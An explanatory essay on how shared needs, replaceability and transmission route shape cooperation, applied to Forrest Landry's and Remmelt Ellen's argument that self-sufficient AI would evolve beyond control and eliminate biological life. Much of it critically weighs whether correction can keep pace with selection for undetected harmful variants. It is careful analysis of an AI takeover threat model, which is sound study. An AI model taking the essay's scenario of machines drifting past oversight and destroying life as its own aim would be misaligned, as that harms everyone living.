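# Shared material dependence, cooperation and the different needs of AI

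## Same needs, common exposure and mutual dependence

Agents share a material dependence when their survival relies on the same physical things, as it does for people who drink from one river or the crew of a ship. Biologists, anthropologists and writers on artificial intelligence have all linked some form of this dependence to cooperation, since an agent that harms a partner it depends on may harm itself too. Whether that reasoning holds depends on what exactly the agents share, because "shared material dependence" can mean having the same needs, being exposed to the same dangers, or depending on each other.

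People need food, air and water, while AI systems need chips, electricity and cooling, which for now people supply. Some writers expect that an AI able to supply itself would have no reason left to treat people well. Forrest Landry argues that the difference in metabolism is enough to rule out alignment, meaning AI behaviour or goals that favour human welfare.

### The boat, the tank and the mill

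Two people sit in a leaking boat. If it sinks, both drown. They have common exposure, meaning the same outside event affects both at once. But they may not need each other. If one of them can bail fast enough alone, that person would stay afloat just as well without the other. Each has a reason to keep the other alive only when the water comes in faster than one person can bail.

Two divers on the seabed share one air tank. They have the same needs in the sense that both require the same kind of resource. If the tank is full and the surface is close, this shared need is harmless, as it is for two people breathing on a hillside. If the tank is nearly empty, each minute one diver breathes from it shortens the other's supply by a minute.

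A baker buys flour from the only miller in the valley, who has no other customer. The baker needs flour and the miller needs a buyer, so their needs differ. But they are mutually dependent, because each supplies something the other needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. Mutual dependence does not require common exposure. If a flood wrecks the mill but doesn't reach the bakery, the baker still has no flour.

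The boat and the valley are both cases of shared fate, meaning that outcomes rise and fall together, whatever the cause. But the cause matters a great deal for cooperation, as simple arithmetic shows.

### When help pays

Bshary and Bergmüller, in *Distinguishing four fundamental approaches to the evolution of helping*, define helping as behaviour that raises another individual's direct fitness. Fitness is an organism's success in surviving and reproducing, and direct fitness counts only its own offspring, not those of its relatives. When helping requires the helper to give something up, they distinguish investment from altruism, which everyday speech mixes. A helper invests when it gives something up now while the other gains, and it may get more back later. A helper behaves altruistically when helping leaves it with fewer offspring over its lifetime.

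Suppose that help costs the helper *C* and brings the partner *B*. Call the helper's stake *s*: the amount by which the helper's own welfare changes when the partner's welfare changes by one unit. The partner's gain of *B* then brings the helper *sB*, and the helper ends up with *sB* − *C*. Help pays when

*sB* > *C*, or equivalently *s* > *C*/*B*.

Suppose a baker spends 2 on mending the mill wheel, and the repair is worth 3 to the miller. If the baker gains 0.8 for every unit the miller gains, because flour keeps arriving, the repair brings the baker 2.4, a profit of 0.4. If the baker gains only 0.5 per unit, the repair brings 1.5, a loss of 0.5. The baker profits from the repair only by gaining more than two thirds of a unit for every unit the miller gains.

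| Helper's stake | Return from the partner's gain of 3 | Left after paying 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −3 | −5 |

The last row describes the divers. One uses two minutes of air to cut the other loose from a net, and the other then breathes from the same tank for three more minutes, so the helper has five minutes less air. The stake is negative because the divers compete for the same air. The three minutes the partner gains are a loss to the helper, in addition to the two minutes used in helping.

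*Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* (Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani, 2024) describes how scarcity produces this result when competition is local and neighbours draw on one supply. A sufficiently negative stake can make it worthwhile to harm a partner even at a loss to oneself. At a stake of −1, for example, giving up 2 to take 3 away from a partner leaves a gain of 1. The paper cites an experiment in which herders could destroy a partner's earnings without benefiting themselves. Herders from persistently poor land did so twice as often as herders from better land. The paper also extends the arithmetic from fitness to utility, meaning an individual's resources and well-being combined, so it covers choices within a lifetime as well as evolution across generations.

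Since *s* is a total, it includes both needs and services. If the trapped diver is the only one who knows the way out of the wreck, the stake may be positive despite the tank.

Common exposure alone does not make people depend on each other. Suppose two farmers' fields fail in the same droughts and thrive in the same wet years. Their harvests are perfectly correlated, yet neither affects the other, and a farmer who carries water to the neighbour's field gets nothing back. Common exposure does, however, produce joint action against the threat. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fire that could take every house in a village. Each villager has reason to fight it whatever the neighbours do, because their own house is in danger. The neighbours benefit as a by-product, without anyone making a sacrifice for them.

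The rule comes from Gilbert Roberts's "Cooperation through interdependence" (2005). Barclay and colleagues, including Roberts, write it as *sb* > *c*. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues give the same inequality in "Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation" (2012), with the example that if a hunting partner's survival will lead to 1.3 more offspring for me, I gain by giving up 1.2 to save that partner. They build a theory of human evolution on it, in which early humans came to need partners in order to eat and so had a direct interest in keeping them well.

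They admit that their theory leaves one problem unsolved. When several hunters have a stake in the same partner's survival, each would prefer that someone else save that partner.

### How easily a partner can be replaced

The words "cannot easily get elsewhere" carry much of the weight in the definition of mutual dependence. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, put replacement into the arithmetic. Two partners cooperate round after round, and each round is worth *b* − *c* to each of them. With probability *w* the partnership goes on to another round, so it lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. One partner can pay *a* to raise the other's chance of surviving the round by Δ*w*. If the other drops out anyway, an equally good substitute is available with probability *f*. Help that nobody sees then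 pays when

(1 − *f*) × Δ*w* × (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *a*.

In the baker's case, the miller is worth 3 a month, and each month there is a 90 per cent chance that the arrangement continues, so the baker can expect ten more months, worth 30. A repair that makes the arrangement certain to continue this month removes a 10 per cent chance of losing that 30, so it is worth 3. If there is no other mill in reach, a repair costing 2 is worthwhile. It is no longer worthwhile once the chance of finding an equally good mill rises above one third.

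Experiments by Barclay and a colleague also found that people were less willing to pay to keep a partner in a game when a good alternative was available. But easy replacement usually increases help that others can see, because such help also attracts future partners. Where partners are easily replaced, people may therefore look very cooperative but do less for someone in real trouble.

A stake can also be one-sided. Barclay mentions a tree that shades the animals beneath it. The animals have a stake in the tree and would gain by protecting it, but the tree grows its leaves for photosynthesis and may get nothing from the animals. A's dependence on B gives A a reason to look after B, but it doesn't give B a reason to look after A.

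### Relatives and partners

Roberts's inequality has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which is much older. In the 1960s, W. D. Hamilton showed how a gene for costly help can spread when the recipients are relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) states the rule as follows: natural selection makes a trait more common if and only if *rb* − *c* > 0, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the actor, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene variant. Between full siblings, *r* is about one half, so help with a cost of 2 and a benefit of 3 does not meet the condition. The benefit would have to exceed 4.

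Biologists have put measured values into the rule. Long-tailed tits whose own nests fail often help to feed a relative's chicks. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* reports that helpers were less likely to survive afterwards, and puts this loss at 0.0287 "genetic equivalents", meaning offspring weighted by relatedness. The helpers' relatedness to the brood averaged only 0.16, but the additional young still outweighed the loss.

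Roberts's formula replaces relatedness with stake, and Barclay and colleagues call it a generalisation of Hamilton's. But a bird that feeds its brother's chicks loses by it, and the compensating benefit goes to its relatives, whereas the baker who mends the mill benefits personally. Under Birch's classification, the repair is therefore a case of direct fitness, and by the stricter definition it isn't altruism.

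Relatedness is also fixed, whereas a stake can change within a day. Stewart and colleagues give the example of two footballers who play for the same club but different national teams. Each benefits when the other plays well for the club and suffers when the other plays well at the World Cup. Similarly, a brother is still related to you when he can no longer do anything for you, but under this calculation you no longer have a stake in a miller's welfare once he stops milling.

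Birch concedes to critics that Hamilton's rule, in its most general form, is close to a tautology. It resembles the statement that a candidate becomes US president if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes, which is true but predicts nothing. The problem is worse here because geneticists can at least estimate relatedness before they look at any helping, while nobody has an equally good way to measure the stake, *s*. Anyone who infers the stake from the help and then explains the help by the stake is arguing in a circle. The inequality is useful for keeping track of the quantities, but the explanation has to come from the facts behind *s*: who supplies what, who else could supply it, and who competes for the same tank.

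### Fitness interdependence

Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence*, proposed one concept to cover these cases. Drawing on Roberts and on earlier work in psychology, they define fitness interdependence as the degree to which organisms "influence each other's success in replicating their genes". Mates are interdependent through their children, and soldiers in one unit through the protection they give each other. Maasai herders become interdependent by pooling risk, giving cattle to partners in need. The concept is meant to explain help that people give without expecting anything in return, which neither kinship nor tit-for-tat explains well. Biologists already used the word mutualism for a relationship in which both parties do better than they would without each other. Fitness interdependence is instead a quantity that can be large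 or small, positive or negative.

Aktipis and colleagues illustrate interdependence with a Ferris wheel. Two people in the same car always rise and fall together. People in neighbouring cars mostly do too, while people in opposite cars move in opposite directions. Someone on the platform is unaffected by the wheel's motion.

The picture does not quite fit the definition. Riders in the same car go up together because a motor turns the wheel. As in the farmers' drought, their outcomes are perfectly correlated, but neither influences the other's. Syme and Balliet (2024), in *Psychological Adaptations for Fitness Interdependence Underlie Cooperation Across Human Ecologies*, read the 2018 proposal as essentially a correlation between two fitnesses. They object that this captures only one of their four dimensions, whether interests correspond. The other three are how much each party's results depend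 on what the other does, whether one depends more than the other (which they call power), and how far the effect of one party's action depends on the other's action.

It is useful to separate dependence from agreement, because parties that need each other can still want opposite things. A baker and a miller depend on each other, but the baker wants a low price for flour and the miller wants a high one. A party that knows others depend on it can also threaten to withhold its contribution. Mutual dependence can therefore lead to hard bargaining as readily as to kindness, although a side whose demands put the other out of business loses a partner it needs.

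It is also uncertain how much help a stake in a partner can support on its own. Leimar and Bshary (2024), in *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, simulated animals modelled on vampire bats, which feed companions that have come home hungry. In groups of two, where each animal had only one possible helper and dependence was strongest, substantial help evolved as long as animals could give less to a partner that had taken more than it gave. When Leimar and Bshary removed this reciprocity, very little help evolved, even though help typically benefited the receiver several times more than it harmed the giver. New recruits replaced dead animals every twenty days, which may have kept the stake in any one partner low. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that those who need a partner will treat it well. Often the partner must also be able to respond to how it is treated.

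### Incentives and dispositions

The argument so far has concerned incentives, which are present gains from cooperating. A disposition is a tendency to cooperate that evolution, upbringing or training has instilled, and it can operate even when cooperating offers no foreseeable gain. Bshary and Bergmüller give the example of a person who pays an unrelated companion's restaurant bill. One explanation is that people live long and meet again, so they tend to return each other's generosity. Another is that the giver enjoys giving. Both can be true, because the first explains why generosity was advantageous and the second explains what prompts the person to pay.

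People help their friends out of warmth, without computing *sB* − *C*. Barclay and colleagues treat such feelings as the psychological counterpart of the stake, though the feelings track it imperfectly. Barclay suggests that friends begin by exchanging favours and come to care about each other so much that they stop keeping count.

This imperfection lets a disposition outlast its cause. Feelings respond to cues, such as a familiar face or an ordeal endured together, and a cue can persist after the stake has gone. Tomasello and colleagues describe a theory, which others call the Big Mistake Hypothesis, that explains much human kindness this way, though they prefer their own account, based on foraging partners. On this theory, our ancestors lived in small groups, mostly among kin, where help nearly always benefited a relative or came back to the giver. People today help strangers they will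 never meet again because the old mechanism still runs as if those conditions held. Cues can also be faked. Aktipis and colleagues warn that leaders who call their followers brothers, or put them through extreme rituals, can induce self-sacrifice where no real interdependence exists.

Not every disposition is this persistent. *Adaptations to infer fitness interdependence promote the evolution of cooperation* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of populations in which some agents always cooperated, some always defected, and others accepted a small penalty to find out how far their interests matched their partner's, then cooperated only if they matched closely enough. Selection favoured this third group in about 65 per cent of the settings tested when encounters varied widely. When encounters were all much alike, the third strategy evolved only if the penalty was close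 to zero.

A steady environment favours fixed habits, and a fixed habit of helping continues after the environment changes, until selection or bad experience weakens it. An agent that tends to judge its stake correctly will cooperate in more kinds of situation than a habitual defector, but will stop once the stake disappears.

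## Forrest Landry's argument that different metabolisms rule out alignment

A disposition to help can outlast the stake that produced it, so people might hope that AI systems trained to care about them would still care once the systems could supply themselves. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, argues that this care could not last. He says two agents become more aligned over time to the degree that they share a metabolism, and less aligned to the degree that they don't. Since machines and organisms use different materials and forms of energy, he concludes that AI able to sustain itself would eventually wipe out all life on Earth, whatever goals people initially gave it.

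### From agency to metabolism

Landry makes his case in a dialogue, *No People as Pets*, which Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises for lay readers. In Yen's version, which is about incentives, machine life and carbon-based life would need such different surroundings that a barrier would have to separate them. Only the machines would be strong enough to maintain it, and they would want something in return. Yen counts three basic things that people can trade: physical labour, intelligence and reproduction. Mature machines would do better at the first two and have no use for the third, so people would have nothing to offer in return for the barrier.

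People can be worse than machines at everything and still have work to sell. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because each hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. But workers need food, which takes land to grow. If machines could get more out of a field by covering it with solar panels than by feeding the people who live there in exchange for their work, Yen's conclusion would still hold.

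A reader named Linda objected that Yen's argument about incentives misses the point, because most people who work on alignment already assume that a powerful AI would have no practical use for humans, and they hope to build one that cares about humans anyway. Landry replied under Yen's summary with what he calls "the general theory of alignment convergence".

Landry starts from the claims that a system must be able to act before it can act in people's favour, and that acting takes energy. These are hard to dispute, but an agent's need for energy doesn't determine what it does with it. A heater and an air conditioner can run off the same socket and push a room's temperature in opposite directions. Landry needs the further premise that how an agent gets its energy shapes what it uses the energy for.

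He then moves from energy to metabolism. To keep acting, an agent must spend some of its energy on staying able to act, by repairing itself and securing its next supply. An aligned agent must also use its energy in a way that supports human wellbeing. The first condition assumes that the agent maintains itself. People maintain present AI systems, much as a surgeon replaces a pacemaker's battery, so the argument applies only to later systems. The second condition is part of what alignment means, and it gives no reason to think that only an agent with a metabolism like ours could meet it.

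The last step goes from metabolism to what Landry calls an "economic" dynamic, in which "what supports a common metabolism will also support a common alignment", and what doesn't support a common metabolism cannot support a common alignment. This step is missing a large premise, that either agents in the long run care only about what sustains them, or agents that care about anything else disappear. Without that premise, a machine could depend on electricity and silicon and still work to keep people well.

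"Common metabolism" also covers relations that have opposite effects. The divers sharing a tank have the same metabolism but compete for air. Bacteria fight over iron that they all need, while plants and fungi with different needs trade with each other. Yen himself, discussing whether AI built from carbon would be safer, points out that chimpanzees share most of our biology and that people outcompeted them anyway. On Landry's theory, chimpanzees should have been among our closest allies. Two agents with half their needs in common should converge on the needs they share and diverge on the rest, but Landry gives no units for comparing the two effects.

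The argument still supports a narrower claim, that an AI made of different material would lack a reason people have to protect the environment. People who foul the air harm themselves, so they eventually have a reason to stop, and everything else that breathes benefits as a by-product. Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) describes this as the reason humanity has any hope of not destroying its environment. People have seen local collapses and know that they could cause a larger one. Losing this protection would be serious, even though it is limited in that cattle benefit from clean air but people still eat them.

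### Substrate-needs convergence

The theory of substrate-needs convergence addresses the premise missing from Landry's argument, that agents which care about more than their own upkeep disappear. An agent's substrate is the physical material it is made of and runs on. Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentors, set out the theory in *The Control Problem* (2023). Petillo's introduction, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, states the conclusion in its strongest form, that nobody can build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life, even in principle.

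Ellen begins with machinery that needs no people to run it, repair it or replace its parts. Chips and motors wear out, so such machinery must include the mines, chemical plants and factories that produce new ones. He therefore treats it as a population of parts, which changes as the machinery learns new software, alters its hardware and connects old parts in new ways. Every change has side effects in the outside world, and a few of these happen to make the parts that caused them last longer or multiply. Those parts become more common, as a useful gene does, without anyone planning it.

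Suppose a thousand automatic factories each learn their own way of running the ventilation. One factory's method happens to dry out the air around it, so its machines rust less and it produces more. When the network builds new factories, it copies the most productive one. After many rounds, the air is dry for miles around every factory and the farms nearby are failing, even though no machine's plans involved farms.

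This differs from instrumental convergence, a better-known worry in which an AI gathers resources because they are useful for almost any goal. In that case the harmful step is part of the AI's plan, where an inspector might find it, whereas in Ellen's account selection acts on effects that aren't part of any plan.

The theory also depends on the difference in materials. Petillo asked whether the theory would hold if laboratories bred living creatures to do the work of advanced AI, and was told that it would not, or only to a limited extent.

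Ellen describes control as a loop in which a system detects what is going on, models it, simulates what will happen, compares the result with its goal, and makes corrections. Each step misses something, and the losses multiply. Selection isn't limited in this way, because it acts on any effect that helps a part persist, whether or not a sensor registers it. Ellen concludes from this that nobody can guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below some acceptable limit. He also draws the much stronger conclusion that extinction becomes all but certain in the long run. Someone could accept the first conclusion, and oppose building such machinery because of it, without accepting the second.

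### Nine steps and the fifth

Petillo, who takes no side on whether the argument is true, lays it out in nine steps, the last of which is the conclusion:

1. No system, however intelligent, can fully sense, model or control the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some of its new parts will favour growth more than the AI intended.
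4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Protecting the original goals against selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, the parts and goals that best serve their own needs replace all the others.
7. The physical needs of silicon machines and carbon-based life are incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
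9. AI will therefore expand until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever values its makers gave it.

Readers who discussed the post called the fifth step the crux, and Petillo agreed that the conclusion fails without it. The first four steps could all be true in a world that stays safe, just as a garden can survive spreading weeds if the gardener pulls them up faster than they spread.

A simple calculation makes the point more exact. Suppose that a growth-oriented part multiplies 5 per cent faster than its rivals in each generation, and that inspectors remove a share *d* of its copies each time. It gains ground only if

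1.05 × (1 − *d*) > 1,

so removing 5 per cent of the copies is enough to stop it. If its advantage were 50 per cent, inspectors would have to remove just over a third. These are demanding figures in some settings and easy ones in others. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that no possible system could keep up with the required rate.

Ellen replies that inspectors remove the variants they recognise, which leaves more room for those they don't, for which *d* is zero. In the long run, correction therefore selects for parts whose harm escapes detection, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This is a real difficulty, but the variant has to stay hidden while its effects grow large enough to kill everyone, and a loss of oxygen from the air is easy to measure.

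Petillo defends the premise with a comparison from physics. The atoms of a gas in a closed container move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is predictable. When three bodies orbit each other, even a tiny measurement error grows exponentially until the forecast is worthless. If the world is more like the three bodies, no AI can foresee the results of its actions. But control doesn't always require foresight. Nobody can forecast next month's weather, but a thermostat with a thermometer and a big enough boiler will still keep a house at 20 degrees. Chaos would prevent an AI from keeping control only if harm spread faster than the AI could notice and undo it.

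A better argument for premise 5 is that selection would not keep the safeguards in working order. Petillo compares rogue parts with cancer cells, most of which the immune system destroys. The comparison alone is encouraging, because defences can keep pace with size. A blue whale has more than a thousand times as many cells as a person but nothing like a thousand times the risk of cancer. However, selection preserves a whale's defences because they keep the whale alive. Safeguards that protect people would do nothing for the machines. According to Ellen, they would slow the machines' reproduction, and selection would remove them, as it would remove a faulty immune system that attacks useful gut bacteria.

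Shared needs would make a difference here. If the machines needed oxygen, parts that damaged the air would damage their own factories, and selection would maintain the safeguard without extra resources. Landry's claim is most persuasive as the claim that, without shared needs, protecting people permanently takes extra resources. But an AI that deliberately guarded its goals might keep providing those resources, and Premise 5 requires that it fail to protect people however much it provides.

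### Heat, oxygen, water and chemicals

Petillo considers premise 7, on incompatible needs, uncontroversial. Yen and Ellen make specific claims about it, and basic engineering supports them only in part.

| Condition | Claim | Engineering facts |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in manufacture | Silica reacts at roughly 500 to 3,000 °C, carbon compounds at −100 to 500 °C (Yen) | Silicon melts at about 1,414 °C, but inside a furnace; the production halls of chip factories stay close to 21 °C |
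| Temperature in use | Computers run best at extremely low temperatures (Ellen) | Cold reduces electrical resistance, but ordinary chips work from about 0 to 70 °C, and data centres mostly run near room temperature |
| Oxygen | Machines would rather avoid it, because of rust (Yen) | Chips need none, but factories use oxygen or steam to grow insulating layers on silicon |
| Water | AI might reduce the supply to protect its hardware (Yen) | Damp corrodes metal, but chip factories wash wafers with large amounts of purified water, and many data centres evaporate water for cooling |
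| Chemicals | Chip production uses substances deadly to people (Petillo) | Correct: hydrofluoric acid and arsine are two of them; factories keep them in sealed equipment, and people work alongside it |

Some of the details are wrong. Ellen gives 1,400 °C as the melting point of silicon dioxide, but that is roughly the melting point of silicon, and silicon dioxide melts about 300 degrees higher. The two chemistries also occur outside Yen's ranges. Diatoms, which are single-celled algae, build silica shells in cold seawater, and industry makes silicon by reacting quartz with carbon at close to 2,000 °C.

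Ellen writes that hardware "would be robust over, and need" a wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can bear. But hardware can tolerate a range of conditions without needing it. A chip that works at 70 °C doesn't need a planet at 70 °C. Its owner just has less reason to worry about one, so the argument reduces to the narrower claim about common exposure. Ellen concedes that machines could measure temperature and pressure and control them locally, but he calls this misleading because innumerable other conditions would matter too. He doesn't specify those conditions, so engineers have nothing to test.

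The scale of a machine economy looks more dangerous than its working temperature. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. A machine economy that used sixty times as much energy as people do now, and drew it from nuclear fusion, would add about 1 per cent to what the Earth absorbs, which is comparable to the present warming effect of the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. If energy use grew 3 per cent a year, it would reach that level in about 140 years, and an economy of machines that tolerate heat could keep growing well past that point.

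Competition for energy and materials is also part of Ellen's case. In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* (2025), he notes that where people and machines need the same atoms or energy, the machines lose whatever goes to people. He adds that people would be useless to the machines as workers but useful as prey. This is hard to reconcile with Landry's theory, because here shared needs set machines against people.

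### Can correction keep up?

Selection requires variation, but computers copy files almost perfectly. A reader of Ellen's 2025 post argued that neither cosmic rays nor worn-out hardware would make software evolve. Ellen agrees that a system can easily repair a flipped bit by checking it against a reference copy, but the variation he has in mind comes from learning. Software that a machine has newly learned has no reference copy, and nobody can say in advance what counts as an error in it.

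That is a fair answer about knowledge, but a system's goals don't have to change whenever its knowledge does. Another reader suggested separating the two by having a fixed controller, stored in many redundant copies, direct other machines that could learn but could not run themselves. Ellen had argued that such a controller would need a second one to correct it, then a third, and so on endlessly. The reader replied that redundant copies can correct each other. Ellen also thinks that constraints this rigid might prevent an AI from ever becoming self-sufficient. The reader pointed out that even if this trade-off exists, it might not begin early enough to matter.

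A third reader asked why a lone superintelligence without rivals would evolve. Ellen answered that its parts are the population that evolves. This requires something other than the AI's own plan to decide which parts get made. In a car factory, the brake pads that wear out fastest are replaced most often, but they don't displace other designs, because engineers choose which design to make.

Engineers run very complicated systems with few failures, and several readers expected a superintelligence to do better still. One reply cited Boeing, where an airliner of the Max family lost a door in flight even though two earlier crashes had led to stricter control. Small lapses, such as missing bolts and a skipped inspection, can combine into a disaster. This example shows that control sometimes fails, but it is poor evidence that failures keep accumulating, since flying became much safer over decades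 in which aircraft became more complicated.

Petillo has a stronger reply. Engineers prevent jets from crashing, but they make little attempt to control what jet travel does to society, and those wider effects influence which aircraft they build next. He believes that control over these wider effects will fall short. The record of such control is mixed. Governments phased out certain refrigerants after people noticed that the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, but people had a personal reason to act because they were the ones at risk of skin cancer.

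### How long would it take?

Given unlimited time, almost anything possible will happen, so several readers asked about the timescale. One expected a superintelligence to correct errors so well that the effect might not be measurable before the sun dies. Ellen writes of "decades to centuries" and reports Landry's estimate that the whole ecosystem would collapse in less than 500 years. He gives no calculation for either figure, and in 2025 he said that working out the rates was beyond him.

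The 2025 post lists his reasons for expecting rapid change. Machines would start with abilities that took living things billions of years to evolve. Software spreads in milliseconds and factories can turn out hardware in weeks, whereas people take decades to grow up. Because the present Earth is so far from ideal for machines, they would change it in larger steps than people have.

These points all concern how fast the machines could change. But fast communication also helps inspectors, and a factory that can replace a part in a week can recall one just as quickly. Premise 5 depends on how fast harmful variants spread compared with how fast the system finds them, and Ellen gives no figure for that ratio.

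### Restraint and departure

The longest exchange about *The Control Problem* was with a reader named Mitchell, who accepted that the pressure from physical needs is real but doubted that it must always prevail. He argued that a more intelligent species can restrain itself collectively, since India's Hindu majority could eat cattle but has refused to for many centuries. He also pointed out that parents toilet-train their children, and thought that an AI might have a comparable instinct against pollution.

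Ellen replied that children depend on their parents and that evolution prepared them to listen. Cattle need nearly the same environment as people and give milk in return for their keep, and some Indians do slaughter or export them. Four thousand years of Hinduism is also very little time for evolution. Among self-sufficient machines, restraint would have to be nearly universal, because a minority that ignored it could keep growing.

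Ellen's first points are good. Cattle that give milk are partners as well as objects of restraint, so they can't show what restraint achieves alone. Another reader added an economic explanation, that a landless family can keep a cow by letting it graze on other people's land. Ellen's last point is weaker, because whether a minority can keep growing depends on whether the majority can stop it, which repeats premise 5. And if four thousand years is too short to test a human custom, a forecast of disaster among machines within five hundred years relies heavily on a speed that Ellen has not calculated.

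Machines might also leave Earth. Mitchell observed that they have the rest of the solar system to work with, and Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* raises the same hope, because machines need neither oxygen nor organic food. Ellen compares this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. A population doesn't make decisions, he argues, and any machines that stayed behind would save the resources needed for the journey and multiply. That is a good reason not to count on machines leaving. But the theory's supporters also insist that oxygen and water are a nuisance to machines, which would give machines a reason to prefer the Moon.

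Another suggestion was that an AI that cared about people and found the theory convincing would shut itself down. Petillo thinks this could work for a system still inside a laboratory. If the system had already spread across the world, he fears that a shutdown would favour the parts that are hardest to switch off. In 2025 a reader proposed that an AI instead arrange its own destruction on a fixed date and leave people the means to build a fresh copy. Drift would then have to cause harm before that date, so whether the proposal would work also depends on the missing timescale.

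### The missing proof

Showing that alignment is impossible takes more than a plausible mechanism. Yen appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave safely. People could still use only programs whose safety they can establish. Yen answers that an AI with full "self-agency" would not confine itself to those programs, but he defines self-agency as having no limits on a system's decisions. Linda saw no strong reason why people would have to build such an AI.

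Petillo reports that some researchers consider substrate-needs convergence provable, but he aims only to show that it is plausible. When a reader asked for a link to the proof of premise 5, the respondent didn't provide one. The respondent asked whether the reader would recognise a proof in an unfamiliar notation, mentioned Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and said that people had to understand the premises before it made sense to move on to the formal reasoning. Gödel's methods were also unfamiliar, but he published them, so other mathematicians could check each step.

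Ellen left formal reasoning out of his 2023 post to keep it short. In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* (2025), he asks whether a self-sufficient AI could correct for the selection of code that harms living things, but leaves the question for a longer post.

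## Symbionts inherited with their hosts

Aphids live on plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids they need. Bacteria called *Buchnera*, which live in special cells inside the aphid, make these amino acids and live on what the aphid supplies. An aphid without *Buchnera* cannot survive or reproduce, and *Buchnera* cannot live outside aphids. A symbiont is an organism that lives with a partner, called its host, for much of the host's life.

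Aphids and *Buchnera* come closer than almost any other pair of organisms to what Landry calls a common metabolism, and they cooperate. But other symbionts live just as closely with their hosts and harm them. Biologists trying to explain this difference have looked mainly at how a symbiont reaches its next host.

### Two routes to the next host

*Buchnera* passes from a mother aphid to her young, which is called vertical transmission. In horizontal transmission, a symbiont leaves its host and infects other hosts, which may be unrelated to the first. The algae that live in corals and jellyfish mostly enter their hosts from seawater.

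Suppose a slow-growing strain of alga lets its host raise six young, while a fast-growing strain drains its host so much that it raises only four. If the algae can reach new hosts only through the young, the slow strain gains six hosts for every four the fast strain gains, and it soon takes over. Now suppose algae also escape into the water, where one in fifty finds a host. The slow strain sheds 100 cells and gains two more hosts, for a total of eight, while the fast strain sheds 300 and gains six more, for a total of ten, so the harmful strain spreads.

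The alga needs the same light, nutrients and shelter in both cases, but the transmission route changes how much it gains from the host's survival and reproduction. With vertical transmission, every additional host offspring is a home for the alga's descendants. With horizontal transmission, the alga gains less, but it usually still benefits from the host's survival because a dead host sheds no more algae.

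Gerardo and Hurst (2017), in *Q&A*, call vertical transmission the condition most favourable to mutualism. They add that it can reinforce itself, because once a symbiont has evolved to be more useful, selection also favours hosts that look after it and pass it on reliably.

### Experiments with viruses and algae

In 1991 James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested the idea in *Selection of benevolence in a host-parasite system*, using a thread-shaped virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Most viruses of bacteria burst the cell to get out, but this kind leaks out while the cell goes on living and dividing, so it can infect new cells or pass to daughter cells. The virus carried a gene for antibiotic resistance, which could benefit its host. When the experimenters let it pass only from parent to daughter cells, it evolved to harm its hosts less and lost the ability to infect new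 cells.

According to *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* (Shapiro, Williams and Turner, 2016), Bull and Molineux followed this up and found that some of the viruses had lost stretches of their DNA and survived only as small pieces of genetic material inside the cell. Others had become part of the bacterium's chromosome. Such a virus can no longer benefit from harming its host, because it can multiply only when its host does.

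Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, ran the reverse test, starting with a symbiont that was already helpful. They let the algae pass only from parent jellyfish to offspring in one treatment and only by infection in the other. The algae that spread by infection evolved to multiply faster inside their hosts and to leave them at a higher rate, and their hosts grew less and had fewer young.

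Both treatments began with the same partners, which had the same needs, so this result counts against the idea that a shared metabolism is enough to align two agents. Algae in the sea mostly spread by infection, yet they have not all become parasites. Sachs and Wilcox found a possible reason in a trade-off between the harm that algae did and their own success, which may limit the damage.

### A virus that stayed helpful

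The experiment by Shapiro and his colleagues had a less convenient outcome. They grew *E. coli* with a virus called M13 in small wells on plastic plates. The virus turned out to help the bacteria there from the start, since infected bacteria grew faster and reached a higher density than uninfected ones. Each day for 20 days, they moved a sample from every well into fresh liquid. They ran four treatments with the virus, each in 18 wells, and varied the share of new, uninfected bacteria they added at each move: none, about 1 per cent of the total, about 50 per cent, or 100 per cent. In the 100 per cent treatment, they moved only the virus, which had to infect a new population every day. Another 18 wells held bacteria without the virus.

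When the experimenters put the virus from the last treatment into bacteria of the original strain, those bacteria grew about as well as ones carrying the original virus. On the usual theory, the virus should have become harmful. The largest improvement came in the wells that received 1 per cent new bacteria, the only ones in which infected bacteria grew significantly faster than their infected ancestors.

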